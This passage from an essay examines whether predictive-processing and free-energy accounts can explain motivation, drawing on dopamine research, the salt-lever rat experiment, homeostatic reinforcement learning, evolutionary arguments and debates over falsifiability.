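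The accounts may also differ about information. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) think that the accounts largely make the same predictions, but that a precision signal should also respond to information that brings no reward. This seems to fit the macaques that wanted to know early how much water they would get, since their dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of finding out. But someone who thinks dopamine signals reward prediction errors can say that the monkeys found the information itself rewarding, which is plausible because they chose it so consistently.

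A third account, older than the precision hypothesis, distinguishes wanting, liking and learning. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and studied what animals could still do after losing dopamine. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", the pull that makes an animal approach them (wanting). They concluded that it isn't responsible for the pleasure of a reward (liking) or for learning what predicts it. This account explains why animals without dopamine learn but don't perform. FitzGerald and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why dopamine bursts look so much like reward-prediction errors, or why stimulation produces a lasting preference.

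The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright used this dispute to argue against predictive processing as a grand unifying theory. In 2017 they compared the main hypotheses about dopamine, which emphasise pleasure, incentive salience and reward-prediction error, and concluded that the evidence favours keeping several explanations. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks one principle makes the others unnecessary. It doesn't rule out the precision hypothesis, which is at least an attempt to explain the findings together. However, FitzGerald and colleagues admit that it explains several important findings poorly.

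The modellers may be right about precision, but they fix the agent's preferences before the first trial, so dopamine only measures the agent's confidence about getting something it already wants.

Some proponents would reject this framing. According to *The anatomy of choice*, active inference has no value function. On this view, states count as valuable because animals so often end up in them, and their value doesn't explain why animals seek them. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* adds that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because psychologists define a reward as whatever reinforces behaviour. It replaces rewards with prior beliefs about how the world should unfold, and explains those beliefs by evolution.

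The charge of circularity is reasonable if we can identify rewards only by watching what animals do, but it applies equally to prior beliefs if we identify them the same way. Either theory needs a way to tell what an animal will want before observing its behaviour, and bodily needs provide one. A researcher can change what a rat's body needs, predict which cue will become attractive, and then see whether it does.

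### The salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats using three levers. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Rats find this disgusting. A different lever and sound were followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

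After at least 50 pairings of the lever with the salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the levers came out without any salt or sugar, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

The first time the salt lever appeared after the injections, the rats went over to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever and the control lever didn't increase, so the injections hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers generally. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, more than 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant.

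The lever had already become more attractive before the salt water started again later that day. When the rats tasted it, they responded as though they liked it, but the lever didn't become any more attractive. After five days with as much salt as they wanted, they had lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but each rat was compared with itself and the change was large. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever might have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive, but that wouldn't explain why the control lever stayed unattractive.

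### Why past errors can't explain it

Suppose a rat learns the value of each lever from reward-prediction errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the salt water is worth −1. After 50 pairings, the salt lever has a value of −0.99. The injections don't change this value, because the rat has had no new experience with the lever. So the rat should avoid the lever the next time it appears.

Leaving out the salt should make the lever less unattractive, but not attractive. When no salt arrives, the outcome is better than the rat expected, so the error is positive. After ten appearances without salt, the lever's value rises to about −0.35, and further appearances bring it closer to zero but never above it. Giving the rat a separate value for "salt lever while short of salt" wouldn't make the lever attractive either, because the rat has never been in that situation and has no pleasant experience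 to generalise from.

Sensory prediction errors have the same problem. The rats already knew that the salt lever meant salt, and the injections taught them nothing new about levers, so they expected the same salt as before but now wanted it. This is very close to what a Humean would expect if beliefs and desires are separate, since the same belief that salt is coming makes a well-fed rat back away and a salt-deprived rat approach.

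Brain activity also suggests that the cue and the need work together. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. The lever together with salt deprivation raised Fos by 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. Deprivation alone caused smaller increases in fewer regions. There were only 21 rats across four conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Similarly, the brain-imaging review *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* found that in people, wanting consistently activated the nucleus accumbens, while needing didn't consistently activate regions associated with dopamine. A need may therefore affect motivation mainly by making relevant cues more attractive.

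### Models that can revalue a cue

One way to get the right result is to adjust the learned value when the animal meets the cue again. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a term, log κ, to the reward the animal has learned to expect. Normally κ is 1, so the term is zero. If the salt water is worth −1 and deprivation raises κ to 10, the expected reward changes to about +1.3. This reproduces the sudden change, but the formula doesn't explain why κ should grow for the salt lever and stay the same for the sugar lever. The rat also has to remember that the lever predicts salt, not just something bad.

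*Reward Bases* describes a model that keeps this information by learning a separate value for each type of reward, which the animal's bodily state then weights. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1. When the rat has plenty of salt, the weight on salt might be −1, so the lever is worth −1. If the weight changes to +2 when the rat is deprived of salt, the lever is immediately worth +2, and the value of the sugar lever stays the same. The rat can use ordinary prediction errors to learn what each lever predicts, but something else has to set the weights.

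Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers an explanation of where such weights come from. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who developed the theory, define an animal's drive as its distance from its bodily set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of something the body regulates, such as sodium or water, and hᵢ* is its set point. The constants n and m determine how quickly drive grows with distance. Reward is the reduction in drive:

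r = D(H before) − D(H after)

If sodium is the only variable, with a set point of 10, and n is 2 and m is 1, then drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose a mouthful of salt water raises sodium by 2. For a rat already at 10, the mouthful is punishing, because drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4. The same mouthful is rewarding for a rat at 4, because drive falls from 36 to 16 and the reward is +20.

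Some recordings fit this well. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired below their normal rate. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

A rat tastes salt well before its sodium level recovers, so the theory has to explain why salt is rewarding immediately. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* assumes that taste predicts the change in the body. Its model reproduces both approach and avoidance, and the results of experiments that put fluid directly into the stomach, which older drive theories couldn't explain. But this assumption explains only the value of the salt itself. An agent that had stored a single value for the salt lever would still avoid it after the injections, even if its rewards came from the homeostatic formula. To approach the lever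 straight away, the agent has to remember that the lever predicts salt and combine this with its current need.

A proponent of predictive processing could welcome these findings by treating the set point as the centre of a Gaussian prediction. The squared distance from the set point is then proportional to surprisal, apart from an additive constant, and reward becomes a reduction in surprisal. On this account, the sodium-deprived rat is much like the cold woman whose brain keeps predicting 37 degrees. This similarity makes the optimistic version of the theory more plausible for bodily needs. But a deprived rat can forecast its low sodium perfectly and still want salt, because its drive comes from the distance between its body and a set point rather than from an error in predicting what it will sense.

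*Needing* (Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu, 2024) gives an active-inference account of this kind. It describes a need as a "pervasive surprise", which measures how far the organism is from its preferred state. In the paper's simulations, a stronger need makes the agent more likely to occupy its preferred states, even without a prediction of external reward. It also raises the precision of the stimuli and actions that lead to those states. This could explain why a salt cue becomes attractive before the rat has tasted salt in its new state, if the rat somehow connects the taste of salt with the state its body prefers.

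The modellers still have to supply the preferred state. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, says that beliefs aren't enough for adaptive behaviour and that an agent must also represent which states are desirable. His agents can have different preferences in different hidden states. A modeller could use this to make salt attractive only during deprivation, but would have to build the connection between deprivation and salt into the preferences.

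The gnawing is also hard to explain with any model in which the rat simply plans how to get salt. During training, the salt water arrived in the rat's mouth whatever it did, so a rat that chose its actions for their consequences had no reason to gnaw the lever. Bosulu and colleagues may be able to explain the gnawing if a need makes the cue itself attractive, but that would bring their account closer to incentive salience.

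### Innate values and learned predictions

Rats don't always know what their bodies need. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. Later, the researchers made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain, though one would expect all the thirsty rats to do so.

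Byrnes explains both results by separating learned predictions from innate values. He describes a world model in the cortex, learned forecasts in the striatum, and largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of these innate circuits implements something like "if short of salt, then salt is good". Salt deficiency can be fatal, so natural selection would favour animals that didn't have to learn this by trial and error.

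The innate circuits have no access to the cortex's model of the world. They receive only certain signals about the future, including a general forecast of how well things are going and many specific forecasts about the body, such as "salt is about to arrive". When the salt lever appears, the specific forecast is the same as before the injections, but the innate circuit now responds to it by making the lever attractive. In the thirsty rats, the cortex could predict sugar water and the innate circuits could respond to thirst, but no forecast of a drink reached those circuits when the rat thought about pressing the lever.

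Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. To get sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. Byrnes thinks specific bodily forecasts fade very quickly over such delays, while the general forecast of how well things are going can last through many steps.

Balleine's first study of this kind, in 1992, provides some support. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full but rarely went on to open the flap, so the change in hunger immediately affected only the last step. This might simply be because the flap smelled of food, but a later experiment also found that direct experience of the new state mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones. Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday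 in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that night after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set out for more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

Byrnes constructed this explanation after the experiments, and doesn't try to show that it is better than every alternative. Still, it accounts for a contrast that is hard to explain with theories in which one system predicts outcomes, compares them with the body's preferences and chooses a plan. A rat with such a system should press the lever for sugar water as soon as it is thirsty, if it knows that sugar water relieves thirst. A proponent could reply that the rats didn't know this and that only the connection between salt and sodium is innate. That reply would explain the difference between salt and sugar water, but not why a rat that is too full to open the flap keeps pressing the lever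 that gives it access to the food.

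## Would evolution produce agents that aim at low prediction error?

Rats have a circuit that makes salt attractive during a shortage, presumably because rats with such a circuit left more young. Proponents of the free energy principle also appeal to evolution, arguing that staying alive requires low surprisal and that evolution must therefore have produced brains that pursue it. If they are right, the taste for salt is one case of an aim that every animal has.

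### From staying alive to minimising surprisal

Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, reconstructs the argument, largely from its supporters' own words. It goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states.
2. Anyone who samples living members of a species will therefore nearly always find them in those states. This makes the states probable, so an animal that survives has low surprisal over the long run.
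3. No organism can calculate surprisal directly, so it minimises free energy instead.
4. The brain controls what an animal does, so the brain must work by minimising free energy.

The opening claim is hard to deny, since a mouse whose blood reaches 50 degrees is dead. But the argument then moves from a biologist's probabilities to the mouse's without showing that the mouse has any. Suppose a biologist takes the temperature of a thousand living mice and finds that 990 are between 35 and 39 degrees. A temperature in that range then has a surprisal of 0.01, and one outside it has a surprisal of 4.6. These figures are true of mice, but they come from the biologist's records. A mouse could stay in the range with a few reflexes that make it shiver or seek shade, without representing any probabilities. A brain can only minimise free energy under its own model, so the biologist's figures don't show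 that the mouse's brain does this.

### Needing something and wanting it

Suppose the mouse does have a model. Demski's objection is that we still couldn't infer what the mouse wants from what it needs.

A commenter on LessWrong defended Friston's idea as a consequence of thermodynamics. The commenter argued that a body can stay at 37 degrees in a more disordered world only by exploiting whatever order it finds there, such as the concentration of calories in bananas. An animal that gets surprised has missed a pattern it could have used, so exploiting order amounts to minimising surprise. Demski could believe that some argument like this worked for an ideal agent, but didn't think we could learn much from it about how brains work. Concluding that avoiding entropy is at the core of our motivation would be like concluding from a market economy that everyone in it is trying to maximise money.

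Nearly everyone in a market economy seeks money because it is useful for almost any purpose. One shopkeeper may want to put her children through university and another may want to retire to a boat, but both will watch their takings carefully, because a shop that spends more than it earns will eventually close. Similarly, an animal has to stay alive for a while to achieve almost any goal, so we would expect it to avoid overheating and starvation whatever it ultimately wanted.

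A motive can respond to something quite different from the need it serves. People die within minutes without oxygen, but the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. Someone who walks into a room full of nitrogen keeps breathing out carbon dioxide, feels no urgent need to leave, and passes out. Our ancestors rarely breathed pure nitrogen, so a brain that responded to carbon dioxide kept them supplied with oxygen.

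Demski also pointed out that people aren't fitness-maximisers. Natural selection favours those who leave the most descendants, but few people try to have as many children as they could raise. If evolution didn't make its own criterion our goal, there is no obvious reason why it had to give us the goal of low surprisal, which is at most a condition for meeting that criterion.

Animals might still aim at low surprisal. Some people come to want money for its own sake, and evolution might similarly have made low surprisal a goal if animals that pursued it had more young. But we could only discover this by studying particular animals and their surroundings, not by reasoning about what survival requires.

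### Two meanings of "minimise"

Williams thinks the argument from persistence looks convincing because "minimise free energy" changes its meaning. At first it means only that one can *describe* a system as if it minimised free energy, and by the end it means that the system has mechanisms that *carry out* the minimisation. Reflecting on what it takes to exist supports at most the descriptive claim. The conclusion about brains requires the claim about mechanisms, but many things persist without such mechanisms.

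One of Williams's examples is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. It has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when the engine slows down, they drop and open it again. Engineers know what every part does, and no part performs Bayesian inference.

Biologists already describe organisms as if they were trying to maximise fitness, while leaving open what is going on inside them. Friston sometimes seems to mean no more than this, as when he writes that you will "appear to sample your world" as if to maximise the evidence for your own existence. But he and his co-authors have also written that avoiding surprise is a truism and that the free energy principle "explains how that truism is realised". Only this more ambitious kind of claim would explain how a brain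 works.

One objection to Williams is that abstract reasoning can explain biological facts without describing any mechanism. R. A. Fisher explained in this way why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, until the numbers even out. Williams replies that Fisher's explanation depends on facts about how selection works, whereas the argument from persistence applies to anything that lasts. Fisher's case also supports Demski, because the numbers even out without any parent wanting them to. Even if a similar argument explained why animals have low surprisal, they might not be aiming for it.

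Hohwy accepts that the free energy principle doesn't imply any particular theory of the brain. One has to add assumptions about the system in question, and he thinks the principle should guide researchers as they do so. Williams answers that the evidence for those assumptions then does all the work. He has no quarrel with the hypothesis that the human neocortex minimises free energy, so long as its supporters defend it with experiments. (Williams (2020), in *Is the Brain an Organ for Prediction Error Minimization?*, had made much the same objection to the claim about prediction error.)

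Defenders of the principle deny that they have confused a description with the thing described. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) likens the principle to a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. If an organism models its environment, an accurate model of the organism will include the organism's own model. This is reasonable for a system that contains a model, but the paper makes the point "under the assumption that systems model their environments", and the example of the governor suggests that a system can persist without modelling its environment in any interesting sense.

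### The power grid and the bacterium

The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle also misses what is distinctive about living things. Her example is the control centre of Britain's National Grid, which keeps the network at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand, and when demand rises it can have a power station in Snowdonia release water from a mountain reservoir. It even depends to some extent on its own success, because it needs electricity and its backup generators can't run indefinitely.

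The centre therefore uses predictions to keep a variable within a narrow range, and would stop working if the variable left that range. But its copper wires and silicon chips would survive a power cut, and it could carry on as before once the supply returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and only its own metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them. If it goes without energy for long enough, it disintegrates, and restoring the supply won't rebuild it.

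Nave concludes that stability is the wrong place to start, because pendulums have it too, so it can't explain why people have purposes. A free energy theorist must either treat purposes as a convenient way of talking or accept that pendulums also have them, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism". Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) develops this criticism, arguing that some advocates, faced with how widely the principle applies, now use it to do away with biological purposes instead of explaining them. According to New Books Network's summary, the book holds that we can't understand what organisms do without considering the chemistry and energy of metabolism.

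Matteo Colombo reviewed the book for the BJPS Review of Books in 2025 and called it "a welcome intervention in this debate". His approval isn't very surprising, since his earlier papers had questioned the ambitious claims made for the principle, and Nave says those papers were pivotal in helping her understand it.

The contrast between the grid and the bacterium seems important because it gives a clear sense in which an organism, unlike a thermostat, has something at stake. But Nave also holds that only self-producing systems can have their own existence as the goal of what they do, and it's less clear that this is the goal animals have, since some of them do things that reliably kill them.

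### The salmon's last journey

Pacific salmon hatch in rivers, grow up at sea, and swim back up a river to breed. They stop eating on the way and die soon after spawning. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer, but it would leave no young, so selection favours making the journey.

Salmon are a problem for the argument from persistence. On Williams's reconstruction, an animal's probable states are the ones we would find it in if we sampled it at random. Suppose a salmon lives for 208 weeks, with 50 in the river as a young fish, 154 at sea, and 4 on its final journey to breed. Being at sea then has a surprisal of 0.30, and being on the final journey has a surprisal of 3.95. A salmon that preferred probable states would stay at sea. Staying would also give it a better chance of continuing to exist, so salmon are a problem for Nave as well. A salmon rebuilds its tissues throughout its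 life, as she thinks an organism must, but then uses them up in order to breed.

Proponents can reply that we should consider the whole life cycle. Most four-year-old salmon in autumn are on their way upriver, so staying at sea would be improbable for a fish of that age. If the fish's model includes the normal course of a salmon's life, the fish expects the journey and minimises its surprisal by going.

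This answers the calculation, but now the explanation depends entirely on what is in the model. Imagine two salmon, one born expecting to swim upriver at the age of four and the other born expecting to stay at sea. Each does what it expects, so both have equally low surprisal, but only the salmon that swims upriver has descendants. So if salmon today expect to make the journey, it is because their ancestors reproduced by making it, not because the expectation gave them low surprisal.

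Another reply is that the lineage persists and the individual salmon is only a temporary part of it. This also covers more extreme cases, such as ants whose workers die by bursting their own bodies to cover an attacker in sticky, irritating fluid, while the colony survives. But a lineage has no senses and makes no predictions, so it has no prediction error to minimise. Its members might help it last by avoiding surprise, by seeking it, or by sacrificing themselves, and we have to study the members to find out which.

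Lineages also don't stay in one narrow range of states. Hohwy's fish out of water is in a very improbable state for a fish, yet all land vertebrates descend from fish. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue in *What Drives the Brain?* that living systems balance stability against some disorganisation, which lets them reorganise in ways nobody could have listed in advance. If they are right, a lineage that kept too closely to its usual states would have trouble evolving.

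### Is fitness the same thing as low free energy?

One could avoid these difficulties by identifying fitness with low free energy. Friston, Thornton and Clark said in their dialogue on the dark room that adaptive fitness and negative free energy are "the same thing". Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, Mind, Agency*, see no reason to believe this, since how well an animal predicts and how many young it leaves seem to be different quantities.

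There is a real mathematical connection in the neighbourhood. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, mention work on the correspondence between evolution and Bayesian inference. If a type of animal makes up a share x of the population and has fitness w, and the average fitness is w̄, its share in the next generation is

x′ = xw / w̄

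Bayes' rule has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence, divided by the average for all hypotheses. In this analogy fitness corresponds to predictive success, so one might think that selection favours good predictors.

Suppose half the voles in a field are homebodies, with an average of 1.5 surviving young each, and half are wanderers, with 1.8. Wanderers will make up 55% of the next generation and 86% after ten generations. Applying Bayes' rule repeatedly to two equally probable hypotheses would give the same figures if one gave each new piece of evidence 1.2 times the probability that the other did. The "inference" here is the change in the population's mix of voles. A wandering vole may meet far more surprises each day than a homebody, but they affect the calculation only if they change how many young the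 vole has.

Veit and Browning also consider a weaker claim, that minimising free energy contributes strongly to fitness but isn't identical to it. They don't find this obvious either, and ask for a detailed account of the benefits and how they trade off against an animal's other needs. A vole that can predict where the owl will be, for example, has a better chance of breeding. However, it gains little from predicting the shapes of clouds, and it may have to give up some accuracy to save energy. Selection should therefore favour accurate prediction where mistakes are harmful. That is a good reason to expect animals to have predictive brains, but not to expect low error to be their goal.

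Hohwy thinks that people who give prediction only a limited role misunderstand what kind of theory the free energy principle is. He compares it with evolution. Nobody could claim that evolution explains 70% of life and something else explains the rest, and if we found that evolution definitely couldn't explain why most spiders have eight eyes, we would start to doubt it everywhere. Similarly, the free energy principle is meant to explain how an organism maintains itself at all. If your lights go out and you find that the whole street has lost power, you stop suspecting that a possum has damaged your own line. In the same way, Hohwy thinks it would be too much of a coincidence if two different explanations both accounted for something as basic as how an organism maintains itself.

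Comparing the free energy principle to natural selection may do the principle more harm than good. Natural selection applies to every species, so we can't infer from it what any particular animal wants. It produced salmon that swim to their deaths and rats that gnaw metal levers. If the free energy principle is universal in the same way, it should be just as compatible with animals that seek surprise as with animals that avoid it. Also, the possum and the blackout are competing explanations because either would be enough to put the lights out, whereas a description of what all survivors have in common doesn't compete with an account of how one of them finds food.

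Hohwy does say where evidence against his view could be found. He allows that structures below the cortex might have evolved independently, and asks whether any brain areas are better described as doing something other than passing prediction errors. Byrnes explains the salt experiment using innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are both below the cortex.

### Choosing a reward by its results

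We can also ask which of several possible motives selection would favour. Hamidi and Deacon cite 2010 work by Singh and others that traces animals' rewards to evolution, including both the rewards for things like food and those behind curiosity. On this approach, an animal inherits a reward function and spends its life learning to increase the reward. Selection favours the reward functions that lead to the most descendants.

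Suppose a young animal's parents feed it for 50 days, while the logs around the nest are empty. Then the parents leave, and for the next 50 days the only food is grubs inside the logs. An animal that can already open logs finds one meal a day. An animal that has never tried to open one needs 20 days to learn, and lives on its fat until then. An animal that cares only about novelty learns early to open logs, but loses interest in the grubs after ten days.

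| What the animal finds rewarding | What it does | Meals found |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Ignores the logs until it is hungry | 30 |
| Low prediction error alone | Stays in the nest | 0 |
| Novelty alone | Opens logs early, then loses interest | 10 |
| Eating, with a little novelty | Opens logs early, then eats | 50 |

The mixture of four rewards will spread if animals that eat more have more young. Animals with this mixture play with empty logs for weeks, for no benefit they could know about. None of these rewards is fitness. Fitness would be almost useless as a reward, because an animal can't learn from its number of grandchildren in time to change its behaviour.

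These numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different winner. If the logs contained venomous centipedes and the parents left a large store of food, the animal that stayed in the nest would do best. So evolution could produce a liking for predictability, and the rats that preferred signalled shocks may have something like it. But we would expect that liking to vary with the dangers each species faced, and to be one motive among others.

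Worley tried to account for curiosity by suggesting that part of the brain expects a certain amount of error and sends a good signal when it finds that amount. Demski replied that the other parts would all steer away from error, so the curious part's signal would have to outweigh theirs. If a brain subtracts 1 unit of reward for each unit of error and curiosity adds 1.5, the animal gets a net bonus of 0.5 for each unit of error. Evolution could have produced the same result by adding 0.5 directly.

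Worley can give a fairly good answer, because the parts of a brain needn't all avoid the same errors. Being in an unfamiliar valley isn't in itself an error for the system that keeps body temperature near 37 degrees, so an animal can hold its temperature steady while it explores. But the animal's behaviour then depends on which errors each part responds to, and evolution has to determine that. Demski suggested simply saying that such a brain minimises "some kind of error".

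Hamidi and Deacon give a further reason to doubt that evolution would produce a single principle of motivation. They describe natural selection as applying a minimal criterion, survival until reproduction, with no error signal guiding it towards a target. Organisms that met this criterion evolved many complex abilities, such as flight and hearing, without selection being directed at any of them. This account understates the competition a little, since animals that survive to breed still differ in how many young they have. But it still makes a collection of separate motives, each good enough in its circumstances, at least as likely as a single drive.

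### How genes could set a goal

Genes have to build whatever motives evolution favours into a brain that learns most of what it knows. This is hard because a person's concept of food, for example, develops through experience, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has proposed a solution that keeps the predictive brain. Organisms had chemical circuits that regulated their growth and energy long before they had brains. Such circuits can do complex things. An elephant grows from one cell into a reliable shape without a brain to direct the process, and many organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. When predictive brains evolved, genes could connect them to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body. Genes therefore didn't have to define every goal afresh in terms of sights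 and smells.

On this account, genes fix the brain's prediction about hunger at "not hungry". Older machinery determines what counts as hungry, and the predictive brain learns which things in the world, from berries to fridges, make the prediction come true. Fear works similarly. The brain recognises a lion, the body releases chemicals in response, and the brain senses the change and takes it into account.

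Kulveit thinks genes could also establish sexual desire and love for family this way. Someone else in the discussion didn't see how bodily signals would make love for family easier to specify, and that does look like the harder case. Even if the body has a signal that falls when a mother holds her baby, something still has to connect that signal to her own baby rather than a neighbour's.

The proposal is plausible for hunger and thirst, though, and it gives the optimistic version of predictive processing a needed account of where its unrevisable predictions come from. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had said only that natural selection could supply an aversion to dehydration, and Kulveit explains what selection could use to produce one.

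Kulveit's account, however, depends on goals that existed before prediction. It holds that organisms were already regulating their energy and avoiding danger before any of them had a predictive brain, and that the new brain took over those goals and found better ways to reach them. Its predictions about hunger get their content from the older circuits, and no improvement in its forecasts would have produced them.

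Worley's view of evolution was similar. He guessed that true Bayesian updating is a fairly recent addition to a brain that mostly relies on fixed set points. He thought the neocortex might well learn in a Bayesian way, but that it influences the rest of the brain only through narrow channels, which stop it from "taking over" and making people true minimisers of prediction error. If so, evolution produced a good predictor without making good prediction the animal's goal.

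## Can the claim be tested, or does it fit any behaviour?

Defenders of the theory have had an answer to every case so far. They say that salmon swim upriver because they expect to, that people leave dark rooms because they don't expect to stay in them, and that a hunger striker refuses food because a political expectation has become more precise than a bodily one. But if the salmon had stayed at sea, a defender could have said that they expected to stay. Critics suspect that the theory fits what animals do only because it would fit any behaviour.

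Sun and Firestone pose a dilemma for explanations such as that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, or give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. If "predict" has its usual meaning, many of these explanations are probably false, since few people have any expectation about, for example, how long they will stay in a room. If it covers whatever leads a person to act, the explanations are true, but no behaviour could count against them.

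Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute about behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, meaning that people repeat actions that have had rewarding consequences. In a 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes, and adults talk to themselves or make music alone, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner had explained such behaviour by saying that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that if "reinforcing" can describe whatever makes someone do something, then saying that a man plays certain music because he finds it reinforcing means only that he likes it.

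Reinforcement survived this criticism as an account of how animals learn, but not as an explanation of everything people do. Sun and Firestone think the same could happen to prediction. The comparison is a little unfair to predictive theorists, because they believe in internal states and Skinner didn't want to appeal to any. If a woman really predicts that she will dance, her brain should register an error when someone holds her still, and a neuroscientist could look for that error.

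### Moving weight between belief and value

Such theories also fit so much behaviour because, in standard decision theory, a choice depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Raising one and lowering the other can therefore leave the choice unchanged.

Suppose a woman walking home in winter comes to a frozen pond, which she can cross or go round. Crossing is a mistake if the ice is thin, and going round is a mistake if it is thick. The table describes three women who would all go round.

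| Chance that the ice is thin | Loss from falling in | Loss from a needless detour | Expected loss from crossing | Expected loss from going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 67% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The woman in the top row thinks the ice is probably thick but would hate to fall in. The one in the bottom row is nearly sure that it is thin, doesn't much mind getting wet, and hates walking. The woman in the middle thinks both mistakes are equally bad, so only her beliefs favour going round. A theorist who wanted to do without values could describe all three women this way. (The rule that turns rewards into prior preferences in active inference uses a similar freedom.)

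We still can't tell the women apart if we give them more evidence. Suppose they see a hole that an angler has cut, and it reduces the odds of thin ice to a quarter of what they were. For each woman, the expected loss from crossing falls from twice that of going round to half, so all three cross.

A decision with different stakes does help. If someone offers each of them a pound for correctly guessing whether the ice is thick or thin before they see the hole, the woman in the top row guesses thick and the others guess thin. This works only if a pound is worth the same to them whether the ice is thick or thin. That is usually a reasonable assumption about what they value, but their choices at the pond can't confirm it.

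### What the complete class theorem proves

The 2025 revision of *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* mentions a theorem that might justify treating the systems the paper models as ideal Bayesian reasoners. This is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A strategy, in this setting, is a rule for choosing an action based on what one observes. It is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Roughly, the theorem is that if the losses are given and some technical conditions hold, every admissible strategy is the best one under some prior, or comes as close as one likes to being the best under a series of priors.

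The theorem takes the losses as given, so it doesn't show that beliefs can replace values. It also doesn't show that an animal has the prior in its brain, or that the prior is accurate. With the losses in the top row of the table, going round is best for anyone who puts the chance of thin ice above about 5%, so that choice is consistent with many priors.

The theorem also doesn't cover all behaviour. Suppose a woman walks halfway round the pond, comes back, and then crosses. Whether the ice is thick or thin, she would have done better to cross at once, so no prior makes her strategy optimal. It can be optimal only if we change the losses, for example by supposing that she enjoys the walk. To fit any behaviour whatsoever, a theory must let us choose an agent's values as well as its beliefs, or include beliefs about the agent's own actions, as self-prediction does.

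Reward theories can also be made to fit any behaviour, because one can always write a reward function that gives 1 for that behaviour and 0 for anything else. Van de Cruys and colleagues make a similar complaint about everyday psychology, which explains charitable acts by a desire to act charitably. They think theories with both beliefs and desires are harder to test, because such theories don't specify how the two interact with the body's basic structure.

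They are right that a theory with two adjustable parts generally has more freedom than a theory with one. But one adjustable part was enough to fit the woman who thought both mistakes equally bad. To test either theory, the theorist needs evidence about beliefs or values that comes from something other than the choice they are supposed to explain.

Researchers can sometimes work out what an animal will find rewarding before seeing what it does, as in the salt experiment. A predictive theory needs a comparable way to find out in advance what an animal predicts, and how precisely. Neuroscientists might look for the brain's response when a predicted input fails to arrive, or estimate precision from how much the input has varied in the past.

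### A framework rather than a theory

Friston gives a more radical reply in an interview that Sun and Firestone quote, where he calls it a "category error" to ask whether a framework is falsifiable. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, which he wrote with Maxwell Ramstead and Dalton Sakthivadivel, argues that the free energy principle has no empirical content, so trying to falsify it would be like trying to falsify calculus. Researchers can falsify only the models they build with it. The paper acknowledges that the model of the particular system does most of the "heavy lifting".

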